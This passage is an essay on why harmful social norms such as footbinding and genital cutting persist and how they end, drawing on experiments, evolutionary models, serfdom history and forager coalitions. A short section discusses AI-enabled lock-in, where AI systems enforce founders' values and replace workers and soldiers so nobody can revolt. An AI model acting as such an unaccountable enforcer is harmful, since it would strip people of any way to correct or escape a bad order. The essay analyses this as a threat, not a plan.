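Mackie argues that footbinding persisted because of marriage. Families looking for a bride took bound feet as a sign of chastity and good breeding. Parents who left a daughter's feet unbound would spare her the pain but, as they saw it, ruin her prospects, and every other family would go on binding. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought footbinding useless but felt obliged to do it for the sake of a proper marriage.

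Mackie calls footbinding a convention, meaning that each person does best by doing what the others do, even if everyone would prefer a different arrangement. Such a convention persists without fines because anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. The players who keep meeting at the poorer of two places are in the same position, as were Swedish drivers before 1967. The rest of continental Europe drove on the right, and the Swedish authorities wanted to switch, but a driver who switched alone would have crashed, so the whole country changed over on a single morning.

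A convention can outlast the reason for it. Mackie thinks footbinding took hold at the imperial court, where it kept the emperor's many women from straying, and that lower-ranking families copied it in the hope of marrying their daughters upward. An ordinary farmer with one wife didn't need it for that purpose, and both would have been better off if she could walk easily. This account of the origin is partly conjecture, since the earliest clear record is an eleventh-century poem in praise of a dancer.

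Mackie applies the same account to infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting that leaves only a small opening. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men thought genital cutting should end. Yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie calls this "a sure sign" of a trap, but the percentages show only that at least 26 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men thought the practice should end and still planned it for their daughters.

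People can also become unable to tell that a custom harms them. An interviewer in Sudan asked infibulated women about urination, and they said it was normal. When she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. Where every girl goes through the operation, women have no healthy body to compare with their own. Some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and no mother wants to risk testing this belief.

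### Misjudged opinions and false enforcement

A norm can also survive because people are wrong about what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) gives several examples. American students felt less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students did. In the late 1960s, white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. A norm that rests only on such a mistake is fragile, because people will drop it once they learn what others really think. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the crowd stops pretending to see the emperor's clothes after a single child laughs at him.

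An unpopular norm is much harder to end if people punish those who openly question it. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) proposed that people who obey a rule only to fit in worry that others will see through them, so they criticise rule-breakers to look sincere. This adds to the pressure that made them conform.

In one experiment, 52 students each tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle. Willer and colleagues had added vinegar to sample C and nothing to A and B. Before giving their own ratings, participants saw those of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by a computer. These tasters praised A and rated B even lower than the vinegary C. After the participant's turn, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the first four and rated B the same as A. Participants then graded everyone's skill at judging wine, half of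 them in public and half in private.

Of the 51 participants with usable data, 27 went along with the majority and rated B below A. Among these conformists, those who graded the tasters publicly rated the dissenter below the others, while those who graded privately rated the dissenter higher. Some conformists may really have preferred A, since 11 participants rated B above A despite the pressure. But Willer and colleagues randomly assigned who graded publicly, so sincere believers should have been about equally common in both conditions and cannot easily explain the difference.

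A second experiment, with 76 students, used a passage of deliberate academic nonsense attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is 4. Those who first saw four favourable ratings and then rated it publicly gave it an average of 2.73. Conformists again graded people who had praised the text higher than a lone critic when the grades were public, but about the same when the grades were private.

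A third study tested whether false enforcement convinces others that the enforcer is sincere. Forty-five students read about a person who had praised the same nonsense text in a group. Some learned that this person had also given a critic of the text a low mark for competence, and others that the person had given everyone the same mark. The students guessed that the person's private opinion of the text was 7.73 out of 10 if the person had marked down the critic, and 6.31 if not.

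These were small groups of strangers judging wine and prose, and they had nothing to lose by criticising the dissenter. Conformity also had limits. In a pilot with 18 people, participants refused to agree when the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's *Faking It Is Hard to Do* also points to cases in which people readily suspected that an enforcer had something to hide.

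### How a few believers can recruit everyone else

Centola and colleagues had already modelled the effects of false enforcement in a large population. They placed 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five agents were true believers in a norm, and the other 995 privately opposed it, with convictions ranging from just above 0 to 0.38. At each turn, an agent takes the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm and subtracts the share enforcing the opposite. If the difference exceeds its conviction, the agent complies. If the difference is more than 0.125 above its conviction, a margin representing the effort of enforcing, the agent also starts pressing its neighbours to comply.

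An opponent with a conviction of 0.2 complies if two of its eight neighbours enforce the norm, which makes the pressure 0.25. If three do, the pressure is 0.375 and the opponent also enforces the norm. Three believers side by side can therefore make enforcers of about two-thirds of the opponents who border all three. These new enforcers put pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm spreads across the grid. Eventually the believers can stop enforcing the norm because opponents enforce it instead.

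In Centola and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on what agents can see. When every agent could see the whole population, five believers had no effect because everyone could tell how few they were. They also failed when scattered at random. They succeeded only as a cluster, where their neighbours mistook a local majority for a general one. Ties to random agents elsewhere made the cascades smaller and rarer once they exceeded about one in a hundred of all ties, and stopped them above one in ten. Among real people, though, close contacts can make judgments of a norm more accurate, as a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives found, because members admitted to their friends that they ate meat.

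Surprisingly, in another version of the model, the norm collapsed after agents who had enforced it for long enough came to believe in it. These converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressing their neighbours to comply. In one typical run, two-thirds of the population had stopped complying by round 600. The collapse happens because converts in the model have weak convictions and tolerate a good deal of deviance. Parents who sincerely believe in a custom may be far more determined to pass it on.

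### Norms that become values

Children often adopt a rule as their own value, and then feel guilt or shame when they break it, even if nobody is watching. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Altruism* (Gintis, 2003) asks how a readiness to internalise norms could have evolved when it leads people to act against their own interests.

His argument begins with norms that benefit the person who holds them, such as cleanliness, hard work and planning ahead. People's inborn desires evolved slowly and fitted badly with societies that were changing quickly. A child who absorbed such norms would therefore do better than one who followed only inborn desires. If having the capacity to internalise lowers a person's reproductive success by a fraction *u*, and a useful norm raises it by a fraction *t*, the capacity pays when

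(1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) > 1.

The same capacity that lets people learn useful norms also lets them learn norms that harm them. Gintis points out that nothing marks a norm as useful or harmful, so a child may learn both that dirt causes disease and that immorality does. People who could pick out only the useful norms would do better, but Gintis thinks this ability would be hard to evolve. Harmful norms can therefore "hitchhike" on useful ones.

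Suppose a costly norm lowers its holder's reproductive success by a fraction *s*. When nearly everyone holds it, teachers, neighbours and rituals instil it in a fraction *γ* of the people who did not get it from their parents. The norm can persist if *s* is less than *γ*. People also copy those who do better without the norm, and if *α* measures how strongly they do so, the norm persists only if

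*α* < (*γ* − *s*)/(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* at 0.3, a norm that costs 5 per cent survives as long as *α* is below about 0.36, while one that costs 25 per cent survives only if *α* is below about 0.07. As in the models of punishment, neither condition includes the norm's effect on other people.

Gintis expects competition between groups to remove most norms that harm the whole group. In a simulation of 256 groups, he gave each group a burdensome norm that could raise or lower its members' reproductive success. Within 100 rounds, more than 85 per cent of people held such a norm and no group with a harmful one survived. But "harmful" here means only that members leave fewer descendants. The result depends on the groups having different norms.

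### How footbinding ended

China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but failed both times. In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against footbinding for their Chinese converts, borrowing an idea from the American temperance movement. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered because it gave the daughters men to marry. Western women founded a national society in 1895, and Chinese reformers founded another in 1897 that eventually had 300,000 members.

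In a made-up example of how a pledge could break the trap, a family's payoff is 0 when every family binds its daughters' feet. Natural feet are better for the family, but only if enough other families accept them. Binding also becomes a little more valuable as it gets rarer, because a daughter with bound feet then stands out. The campaign persuades families that binding is half a point worse than they had thought and natural feet half a point better.

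| Share of other families choosing natural feet | Binding, before the campaign | Natural feet, before the campaign | Binding, after it | Natural feet, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops binding alone has a payoff of −2. If slightly more than a quarter of families stop together, each of them is better off than when everyone was binding. But the rest still gain by binding until a third of families have stopped. Families that have pledged to stop are also tempted to bind, which is one reason to make the pledge public, so that breaking it brings dishonour. The campaign then lowers the tipping point from a third to a sixth. The quarter who have already pledged are more than a sixth, so every remaining family does better by stopping too.

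Mackie cites figures on footbinding from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking. The share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. The figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since many older women still had bound feet in 1919. Mackie doubts that general modernisation explains such a sudden fall. Changes in how Chinese families arranged marriages came later and more slowly, and a missionary writing in 1865 had expected footbinding to spread as more families could afford it.

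### Later challenges to Mackie's account

The anthropologist Hill Gates told Mackie before his article appeared that the women in her surveys rarely recalled any campaign against footbinding. Mackie replied that villagers could have followed the example of city families without hearing the arguments. Bossen and Gates later offered a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with 1,800 elderly women. They argue that binding made young girls sit still and do handwork such as spinning and weaving, which their families sold, and that families stopped binding girls' feet when factories made this work worthless.

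Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed two surveys covering about 7,500 women born before 1943 in inland China, 57 per cent of whom had ever had bound feet. Girls who made handicrafts for sale were more likely to have had their feet bound. Whether a girl had heard of the government's ban made no detectable difference. The paper cites earlier research which found that, for most women, footbinding did not improve their chances of marrying or of marrying into a richer family.

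The finding about marriage is weaker evidence against Mackie's account than it first appears, because a false belief that men insist on bound feet could sustain the convention just as well as a true one. But women went on believing that bound feet led to better marriages even as the practice ended, which his account does not easily explain. The surveys are also limited because they reached few elite women and none of the cities where the pledge societies were strongest, and because a girl's knowledge of the ban only roughly indicates what her parents knew. Mackie may be right about educated city families, and Bossen and Gates may be right about the villages.

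What it takes to end a harmful norm like footbinding depends on which explanation of it is right. In Mackie's account, nearly everyone would gain by stopping together, so a credible promise to do so may be enough. If instead footbinding kept daughters at profitable work, the household gained while the girl bore the pain, and her parents had a reason to continue whatever the neighbours did.

Mackie reported that villagers in Senegal had come up with public pledges against genital cutting by 1998 without knowing of his theory that cutting is a convention, and that the idea was spreading to nearby villages. But if cutting were a convention, nearly all the families in a community should cut, or nearly none. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in Sudan in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, partly by looking for the henna that families put on a girl's feet after she has been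 cut. According to Quartz's *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters*, they found rates in between, with cutting and non-cutting families living side by side. The University of Zurich quotes Vogt's warning that a public declaration may therefore attract only families already inclined to stop.

### Lock-in

In both explanations of how footbinding ended, the cause was outside the custom, either foreign critics and their example or factory yarn. A social order that shut out such influences could keep its norms for much longer. Lock-in occurs when a set of norms has become very hard to change from inside or outside.

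*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change among the things that made past institutions unstable. The table also lists exit and revolt, along with ways a very well coordinated order might deal with each cause.

| Cause of change | How it loosens norms | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | They conquer the order, or show its members another way to live | A single world order, or a pact between powers not to interfere with each other |
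| Exit | People leave and take their work elsewhere | Closed borders, or the same rules everywhere |
| Succession | Rulers die and their heirs want something else | AI systems that do not age and keep carrying out the founders' instructions |
| Drift | Each generation learns the rules slightly differently | Exact copies of the rules, regularly checked against each other |
| Revolt | Soldiers and workers refuse to obey | Machines that do the policing and the work |

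Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them competently for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". If each human generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on a rule unchanged, the rule has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. Suppose instead that a computer holds nine copies, each with a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted in a given year, and restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. The rule would be lost only if at least five copies failed in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in eight trillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which would not be true if someone sabotaged them all.

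Preserving the words of a rule is easier than preserving how people apply it. An AI system told to treat people fairly would have to apply that instruction to situations the order's founders never imagined, and what it learned might change how it understood fairness. The order could forbid any inquiry that might lead to new values, but new technology keeps raising moral questions, and the ban could leave the order unable to deal with them. Strong rivals would exploit that weakness, but the order might survive if it had none.

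Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about technical feasibility, not likelihood. Someone would first have to win control or get all the major powers to agree. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* lists the idea among the weakest parts of the blog's case for the importance of this century, and describes the blog's earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". History offers little guidance, because every past ruler depended on people who could die, leave or disobey. The Kim family has controlled North Korea since 1948, through two successions, but that is still shorter than one long human life.

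### The price of stopping value erosion

Alexander's main hope against value erosion was coordination. To stop erosion completely, an order would have to prevent its members from gaining an advantage by giving up something valuable, have no outside rivals who were free to do so, and keep its own values from drifting. An order with this much control could block improvements just as effectively. A family that left its daughter's feet unbound was breaking a rule that most of its neighbours thought decent and necessary, and an order strong enough to stop every departure from its norms would have stopped that family too. Without outside rivals, the order would also lack the outside tests that might correct a bad norm.

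Suppose a society could permanently lock in its present norms. If all that matters is whether its norms are good in the long run, it should do so only if they are more likely to be good now than to end up good if left open to change. Someone who expects competition to erode values will think norms left open are unlikely to end up good. But people are poor judges of whether their present norms are good. Mothers who bound their daughters' feet mostly believed they were doing their best for the girls, and the Sudanese women thought their condition was normal. After lock-in, there might be no foreigners left to make anyone doubt such beliefs.

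How much a society would lose by giving up outside tests of its norms depends on how good those tests are. Competition between groups is a poor test for cruelty because it removes norms that make a group weak. Footbinding survived the Manchu conquest of China even though the conquerors disapproved of it. Seeing how other people live may do more to correct a norm than losing a war, and a political order could allow such contact without allowing ruinous competition.

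Coordination can also correct bad norms. Sweden moved millions of drivers to the other side of the road in one morning because they all obeyed the same authority. The Manchu emperors issued decrees against footbinding, but families ignored them. A well-coordinated order could end such a custom as quickly as Sweden switched lanes, if those in charge wanted to. It might also make only a few rules permanent, such as the freedom to criticise and to leave, and let all the others change. But defending those freedoms against anyone who could gain by abolishing them would require much of the same power to make people obey.

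## When people can leave or resist

In most of the models so far, people cannot choose which group they belong to. The students in Melbourne could not leave a game that lost them money, and in Alexander's example of the country of electric shocks, citizens apparently cannot emigrate. Real people can sometimes leave, join a better group or band together against whoever is mistreating them. Each of these options could push selection towards norms that are good for members, even if no group conquers another.

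### A game that people can refuse to play

Fowler's challenge to Boyd and Richerson's "anything else" result begins with a choice between joining a hunting party and hunting alone. In Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, a large population contains four types of people:

- Contributors join a common project and pay *c* towards it.
- Defectors join but pay nothing.
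- Non-participants stay out and get a fixed payoff *σ*, their outside option.
- Punishers contribute, fine defectors, and also fine contributors who do not punish.

Let *x<sub>C</sub>*, *x<sub>D</sub>*, *x<sub>N</sub>* and *x<sub>P</sub>* be the shares of the four types. Everyone who joins gets an equal part of the proceeds,

*B* = *b*(*x<sub>C</sub>* + *x<sub>P</sub>*)/(1 − *x<sub>N</sub>*),

where *b* is what each member gets if all of them contribute. The number *p* measures how much fines hurt a defector, and *k* how much it costs to impose them. For contributors who fail to punish, both numbers shrink by a factor *α* between 0 and 1.

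| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contributor | *B* − *c* − *αp x<sub>P</sub>* |
| Defector | *B* − *p x<sub>P</sub>* |
| Non-participant | *σ* |
| Punisher | *B* − *c* − *k x<sub>D</sub>* − *αk x<sub>C</sub>* |

People copy those who do better. Without punishers, this makes the population cycle. Defectors do better than contributors and take over, until there is nothing left to share. People then do better by staying out than by joining, so they leave. Once nearly everyone has left, a few contributors can benefit from running the project among themselves, and the cycle begins again.

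Punishers end the cycle. Fowler proved that only a population made up entirely of punishers can resist every small group of newcomers, provided that the project pays better than staying out (*b* − *c* > *σ*) and the fines exceed what a defector saves (*p* > *c*). With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *p* = 2, *k* = 1 and *α* = 0.1, which are among Fowler's own figures, and an assumed *σ* = 1, each punisher gets 2. A lone contributor who does not punish gets 1.8, and a lone defector or non-participant gets 1. Punishers can hold off defectors as long as defectors make up less than (*p* − *c*)/(*k* + *p*) of the population, which is a third in this example.

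Punishers can also begin to spread among non-participants, because the first one has nobody to fine and gets 2 from the project while the others get 1. The first of Boyd and Richerson's moralists, by contrast, would have to fine a whole group of defectors.

Fowler also concluded that if people can stay out, punishers can evolve and persist only when *b* − *c* > *σ*, so punishment cannot enforce every rule. Under the harmful rule in the earlier example, members got −5 by obeying and −5.7 by breaking it alone, so anyone who could leave and get 0 would go. When people have that option, a rule can last only if *b* is above 1, rather than above −18, so members must gain from it.

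### Two corrections

Fowler's model makes it too easy for punishers to win. In *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006) modelled the individual interactions more carefully and found that the population could either settle into a mixture of punishing and non-punishing cooperators or keep cycling with no punishers.

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) traced the problem to two assumptions in Fowler's model. The first is that a single contributor can run the joint project alone and keep the whole return, which is how the first punisher does better than the non-participants. The second is that punishers can fine contributors for not punishing even when there are no defectors, so nobody could have noticed the omission. Without these assumptions, the equations for an infinitely large population give no definite result, so Hauert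 and colleagues turned to a finite population, in which chance matters.

The model has a population of 100 people. In each round, five people chosen at random can join a public goods game or stay out and get 1. If only one of them wants to play, there is no game and that person also gets 1. Each contribution of 1 triples in value, and the participants share it equally, so five contributors net 2 each, while five defectors get nothing. A punisher can pay 0.3 to fine a defector 1. People tend to imitate those who do better, and very occasionally switch type at random.

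The table gives the share of time that the population spends with nearly everyone of one type.

| | People may stay out | Everyone must join | People may stay out, but punishers fine them for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers | 72% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperators who do not punish | 14% | 0% | 24% |
| Defectors | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| Non-participants | 9% | – | 28% |

The option to stay out helps because it makes games smaller. In a game of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed, so even a selfish person should contribute. In a game of five, the same unit returns only 0.6. When most people stay out, most games are small, contributors do well and punishers have few defectors to fine. Few people stay out in the long run, but as *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* points out, cooperation depends on them. Even after punishers succeed, cooperators who never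 punish can gradually replace them by chance, because both earn the same while nobody defects. Defectors then return.

Boyd accepted this part of the argument. According to Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, he and the anthropologist Sarah Mathew called it "the first cogent mechanism that can jump-start the evolution of punishment". Their praise concerned how punishment begins. Hauert and colleagues assumed that the project was worth joining, so their simulations do not test how well the option to leave protects people from a harmful norm.

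### When the group punishes people who leave

Fowler's punishers ignore non-participants, and his limit on harmful norms depends on this. Suppose that punishers also fine anyone who stays out, by a total of *q*. A population of punishers then holds together whenever

*b* − *c* > *σ* − *q*.

With a large enough *q*, punishment can again enforce almost anything. In the example of 20 people under a harmful rule, the 19 who remain could each fine a leaver 0.3. The leaver would end with −5.7, which is worse than the −5 from staying. The group could also keep people from leaving by reducing *σ*, perhaps by seizing the land a leaver would farm or persuading neighbours to send runaways back.

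Fines for leaving make it harder for punishers to get started (last column of the table), but Hauert and colleagues found that the fines make punishment more stable once it is common. A group could therefore attract volunteers with a project worth joining and later penalize leaving.

People who stay out of the game may also punish others. In *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) let all participants and non-participants punish any type they liked. Three ways to act in the game and eight combinations of types to punish gave 24 strategies, compared with the four that Hauert and colleagues had allowed. Averaged over 100,000 random choices of the payoffs, people cooperated 34 per cent of the time without punishment, 87 per cent when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished, and 34 per cent with the full set of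 strategies. Defectors who punished non-participants kept non-participants from taking over, and non-participants who punished cooperators kept cooperators from taking over. Each type used punishment to protect its own position, and everyone would have been better off without punishment.

Rand and Nowak also ran online experiments in which some people preferred a fixed payment to playing a public goods game. When these people later had to play, they punished high contributors more than other participants did. This fits the simulation, although Rand and Nowak acknowledge other possible explanations.

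In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) found that the favourable result of 2007 still holds if participants can punish each other in any way they like but non-participants can neither punish nor be punished. It fails only when participants and non-participants can punish each other. Someone who quits a hunting party but stays in the same camp can still punish and be punished, while someone who leaves to hunt in another valley may be out of reach.

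### A low bar

Even a safe exit guarantees people very little. If staying out gives people 1, a norm that gives members 1.1 passes Fowler's test, and so does one that gives them 10. A famine outside the group would help a harsh norm pass, even if the group treated its members the same as before.

The model also gives every punisher the same payoff, whereas real groups can offer different terms to different people. Suppose two people can make 20 units together, but alone one would get 8 and the other 1. If they split the 20 units into 18 and 2, each still gets more than they would alone. The person with the worse alternative can threaten to leave, but that threat secures only slightly more than 1 unit. Some people can hardly leave. A six-year-old Chinese girl could not leave the marriage market, and the parents who could have withdrawn her were binding her feet.

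The freedom to opt out doesn't protect outsiders either. Hauert and colleagues include a raiding party among their examples of a joint enterprise that people might decline. Being free to stay home protects a raider from leaders who keep too much of the loot, but the people in the next village cannot opt out of being raided.

A good outside option can also prevent cooperation that would have left everyone better off. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, added non-participants to the 2003 simulation of groups at war. They also made contributions benefit group members, so that everyone in a fully cooperative group got a payoff of 1.3. The option to stay out increased cooperation only in groups of 80 or more, and only if its payoff was between about 0.8 and 1. When its payoff was 1.05, cooperation fell sharply. A contributor gets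 1.05 when half the group cooperates, so when fewer than half cooperate, people do better by leaving, and the group never reaches the 1.3 that everyone would prefer. In groups of 60 or fewer, the option tended to reduce cooperation whatever its payoff.

### Moving to a better group

People who leave one group usually join another. The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that such "foot voting" could help solve the free-rider problem in local government, according to Sjödin's article on migration between groups. If people move to places with better norms and adopt those norms when they arrive, the norms spread without war.

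The earlier contest between norms A and B shows how much difference this could make. B makes a group 20 per cent stronger than A does, but leaves its members with a welfare of 6 instead of 10. Suppose some people living under B move to groups under A after each round of growth, and those groups accept them.

| Share of B's people who move each round | Share living under B in the long run | Mean welfare in the long run |
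|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 40% | 8.4 |
| One in six or more | 0 | 10.0 |

A modest flow of migrants is enough to stop the harsher norm from taking over. This gives B's rulers a strong reason to close the border, because B wins completely if it is closed.

In Boyd and Richerson's model of this process (*Voting with Your Feet*, 2009), people move towards societies where life is better, and within each society they do best by following whichever norm is already common there. If the advantage of following the local norm is strong enough to keep the societies different, the norm that makes a society attractive always becomes the more common one, but it never eliminates the other. If migration is stronger, the result depends on how big the societies were initially as well as how attractive they are. A large flow of newcomers can change a small society's norms before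 the newcomers adopt them.

So selection by migration works through members' welfare, while Fowler's condition works through it only up to the level of the outside option. But migrants respond to the welfare they can see and expect to share. A country that grew rich by plunder may attract more of them than a peaceful, poorer one, and European settlers moved in large numbers to places that treated settlers well and the existing inhabitants terribly.

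Migrants also need a group that will accept them. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups in which candidates for membership had reputations. Cooperation did not last when anyone could join, but it did when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. The power to refuse keeps out people who would exploit the group, but it can also keep out people because they are ill, poor or of a different colour, and they are then stuck in the group they wanted to leave.

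### Scarce workers and serfdom

Serfdom bound peasants to a lord's estate and usually required them to work the lord's land. Its long history is therefore a test of what happens when people's chances elsewhere improve.

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Workers became scarce, and a peasant who disliked one lord's terms could often find another lord with empty holdings. Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to try to hold wages at pre-plague levels and stop workers from leaving before their terms ended. Landowners as a group stood to gain from this law, but each could gain more by quietly paying extra. Wages still rose over the following decades, and by about 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

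Russia also had few workers and plenty of land, but its laws made it harder for peasants to leave. The code of 1497 allowed them to leave only in the two weeks around St George's Day in late autumn, after paying a fee. From the 1580s the government began to suspend even this right, and the code of 1649 let lords reclaim runaways without any time limit. Serfdom lasted until 1861.

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that plentiful land gives landowners a reason to want serfdom. A free peasant with access to empty land will not work for a lord for less than that land would yield, so landowners who hope to live off peasants' labour must stop them from leaving. On his argument, a better outside option helps workers only if their masters cannot take it away, and it makes taking it away more profitable. Domar knew that England after the plague was a problem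 for his argument, since workers were scarce there too and serfdom did not return.

In 1976, the historian Robert Brenner argued that a shortage of labor alone could not explain why serfdom declined in western Europe but later grew harsher in large parts of the east, since population had fallen across much of the continent. He thought the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. In western Germany, for example, villagers had long experience of managing common land and resisting their lords together, while villages further east were weaker.

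Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky put the two effects into one model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). Labour scarcity raises the value of what workers produce, so employers gain more by coercing them, but it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes coercion more expensive. Either effect can be larger. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested which one was in *Was Domar Right?* (2017), using records of more than 11,000 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Where there was more land for each worker, lords on the whole extracted more forced labour. Bohemian lords already had the legal power to hold their serfs, so the result shows what scarcity does when workers have little chance to leave. Still, it is clear evidence against the idea that people whose work is in demand will get better treatment.

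### Coalitions against bullies

Brenner's western peasants did better partly because they could resist together. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks such resistance is much older than farming and shaped human nature. Chimpanzees and bonobos sometimes gang up on an overbearing male. *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm 2014) argues that human foragers go much further, because they carry lethal weapons and can agree that a bully deserves to die. A strong man can dominate any one of his neighbours, but the rest of the band can kill him while he sleeps, at little risk to themselves.

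Boehm links this to hunting. About 250,000 years ago, people in Africa began to live largely on medium-sized animals such as antelope. One carcass would feed a whole band only if no dominant male took most of it. Mobile foragers today treat a large carcass as common property and let a neutral person divide it. They also expect a good hunter to be modest and never to give orders. Boehm argues that over many generations the killing, shunning and shaming of bullies and thieves favoured people with a conscience, who could restrain themselves before the band punished them. This selection acts on differences between individuals, so it does not depend on competition between bands.

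This mechanism comes closer than the others to selecting for equality, because it protects ordinary members from their most powerful neighbour whether or not that makes the group richer. As evidence, Boehm surveyed records of 50 foraging societies of the type he thinks was common before farming. In 24 of them, observers reported that the group had killed someone for an offence.

| Offence | Reports |
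|---|---|
| Intimidation by sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Other tyrannical behaviour | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Incest, adultery or premarital sex | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo | 5 |
| Theft or cheating over meat | 2 |
| Betrayal and other serious offences | 4 |
| Not stated | 7 |

Boehm stresses that intimidation accounts for 21 of the 45 reports, far more than any other offence, but 11 of those 21 concerned sorcery. Some of the accused may really have frightened their neighbours with talk of magic, while others may only have been unpopular when somebody fell ill, and a person cannot disprove a charge of sorcery. Sorcery, sex and taboo account for 22 of the 45 reports, nearly half. The readiness to act together that let people remove a murderer also let them kill somebody for sex before marriage, as Boyd and Richerson's result would lead us to expect.

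The records cover only about a century and are far from complete, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such killings were in prehistory. Boehm's account of their genetic effects is a hypothesis. The equality also had limits. Boehm says that the rule of humility applied less to women's standing than to men's, that men sometimes killed rivals over women, and that foragers joined together to raid their neighbours.

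Coalitions need individuals to have roughly equal power, a condition that the AI researcher Beren Millidge also sets for cooperation among AI systems. In a forager band, anyone with a spear is dangerous to everyone else. But a ruler who controls a granary can pay guards, who can stop people from meeting to plan anything. Hume's creatures could not resist through coalitions because even all of them together would be too weak.

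### The secret handshake

People who are too weak to resist openly may still be able to treat each other better. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, made this idea precise with what game theorists call the secret handshake. Suppose everyone is stuck with the custom of meeting at the worse of two places, where each person gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Then a few people appear who recognise each other by some signal. They meet each other at the better place and everyone else at the worse one. If they make up a share *ε* of the population, their average payoff is 1 + 2*ε*, while the others get 1. They therefore spread, and the bad custom disappears.

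Unlike the families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet, these people lose nothing while they are few, so they don't need to reach a tipping point. If the argument held generally, selection would eventually remove a norm whenever an alternative suited everyone better. Later theorists proved a version of this for people who can see each other's preferences.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, objects that a strategy of recognising others and adjusting to them is more complicated than always doing the same thing, and so takes more effort to learn and use. In the meeting example, suppose that recognising the signal lowers a newcomer's payoff by 0.1. The newcomers then do worse than everyone else until they make up 5 per cent of the population, so a small group of them cannot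 spread. The paper adds that complexity may also put the moralists of 1992 at a disadvantage, because they must keep track of who obeyed, who punished and who failed to punish. This would reduce the number of bad norms that punishment can sustain, but the paper only suggests this and does not model it.

Impostors are another problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where someone who gives the signal and then defects gets 5. Nobody gains by faking the signal in the meeting game, since both people want to end up in the same place. The handshake also has to stay hidden from anyone who would punish it. Two friends can ignore a food taboo at home without being seen, but a family can't keep a daughter's unbound feet secret because the whole village will see them.

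When the handshake works, it selects for efficiency among the people who share the signal. Robbers can use it as well as their victims can. It also does not correct unfair terms. When green people take 7 and yellow people take 3, they already divide all 10 units, so no signal can produce an outcome that both would prefer. Yellow people who recognised each other could agree to strike by refusing the 3, but they would get nothing from green people until green people gave way.

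## Whether morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation

When green people take 7 units and yellow people accept 3, they are cooperating, so anyone who calls the split unfair is judging it by some standard besides cooperation. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks moral standards are themselves ways of cooperating. In his theory, morality is the collection of instincts, customs and institutions that solve the problems people face when they could gain by working together. If he is right, selection for cooperation is already selection for morality, and the optimistic reply needs no further premise to connect the two.

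### Seven problems and seven virtues

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from game theory, which describes several problems of cooperation besides free riding. It lists seven kinds of behaviour that solve these problems and predicts that people in every culture will think all seven morally good.

The list includes bravery and deference because the theory treats showing strength and yielding to it as forms of cooperation. Two animals that want the same carcass can fight until one is badly hurt, or they can compare their strength and let the weaker give way, which is better for both. The theory traces people's admiration for courage and respect for superiors to contests like this.

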